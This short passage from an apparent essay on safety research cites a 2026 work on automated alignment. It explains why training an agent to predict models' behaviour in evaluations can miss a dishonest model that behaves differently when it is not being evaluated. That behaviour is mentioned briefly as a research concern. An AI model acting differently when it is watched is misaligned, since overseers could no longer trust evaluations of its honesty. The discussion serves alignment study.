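*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a similar gap in safety research. Suppose developers want an AI agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, but can't reliably grade such designs. They could instead train the agent to predict how models behave in evaluations, since they can check those predictions. But the agent would then learn only how models behave during evaluations, and a dishonest model might behave differently elsewhere.
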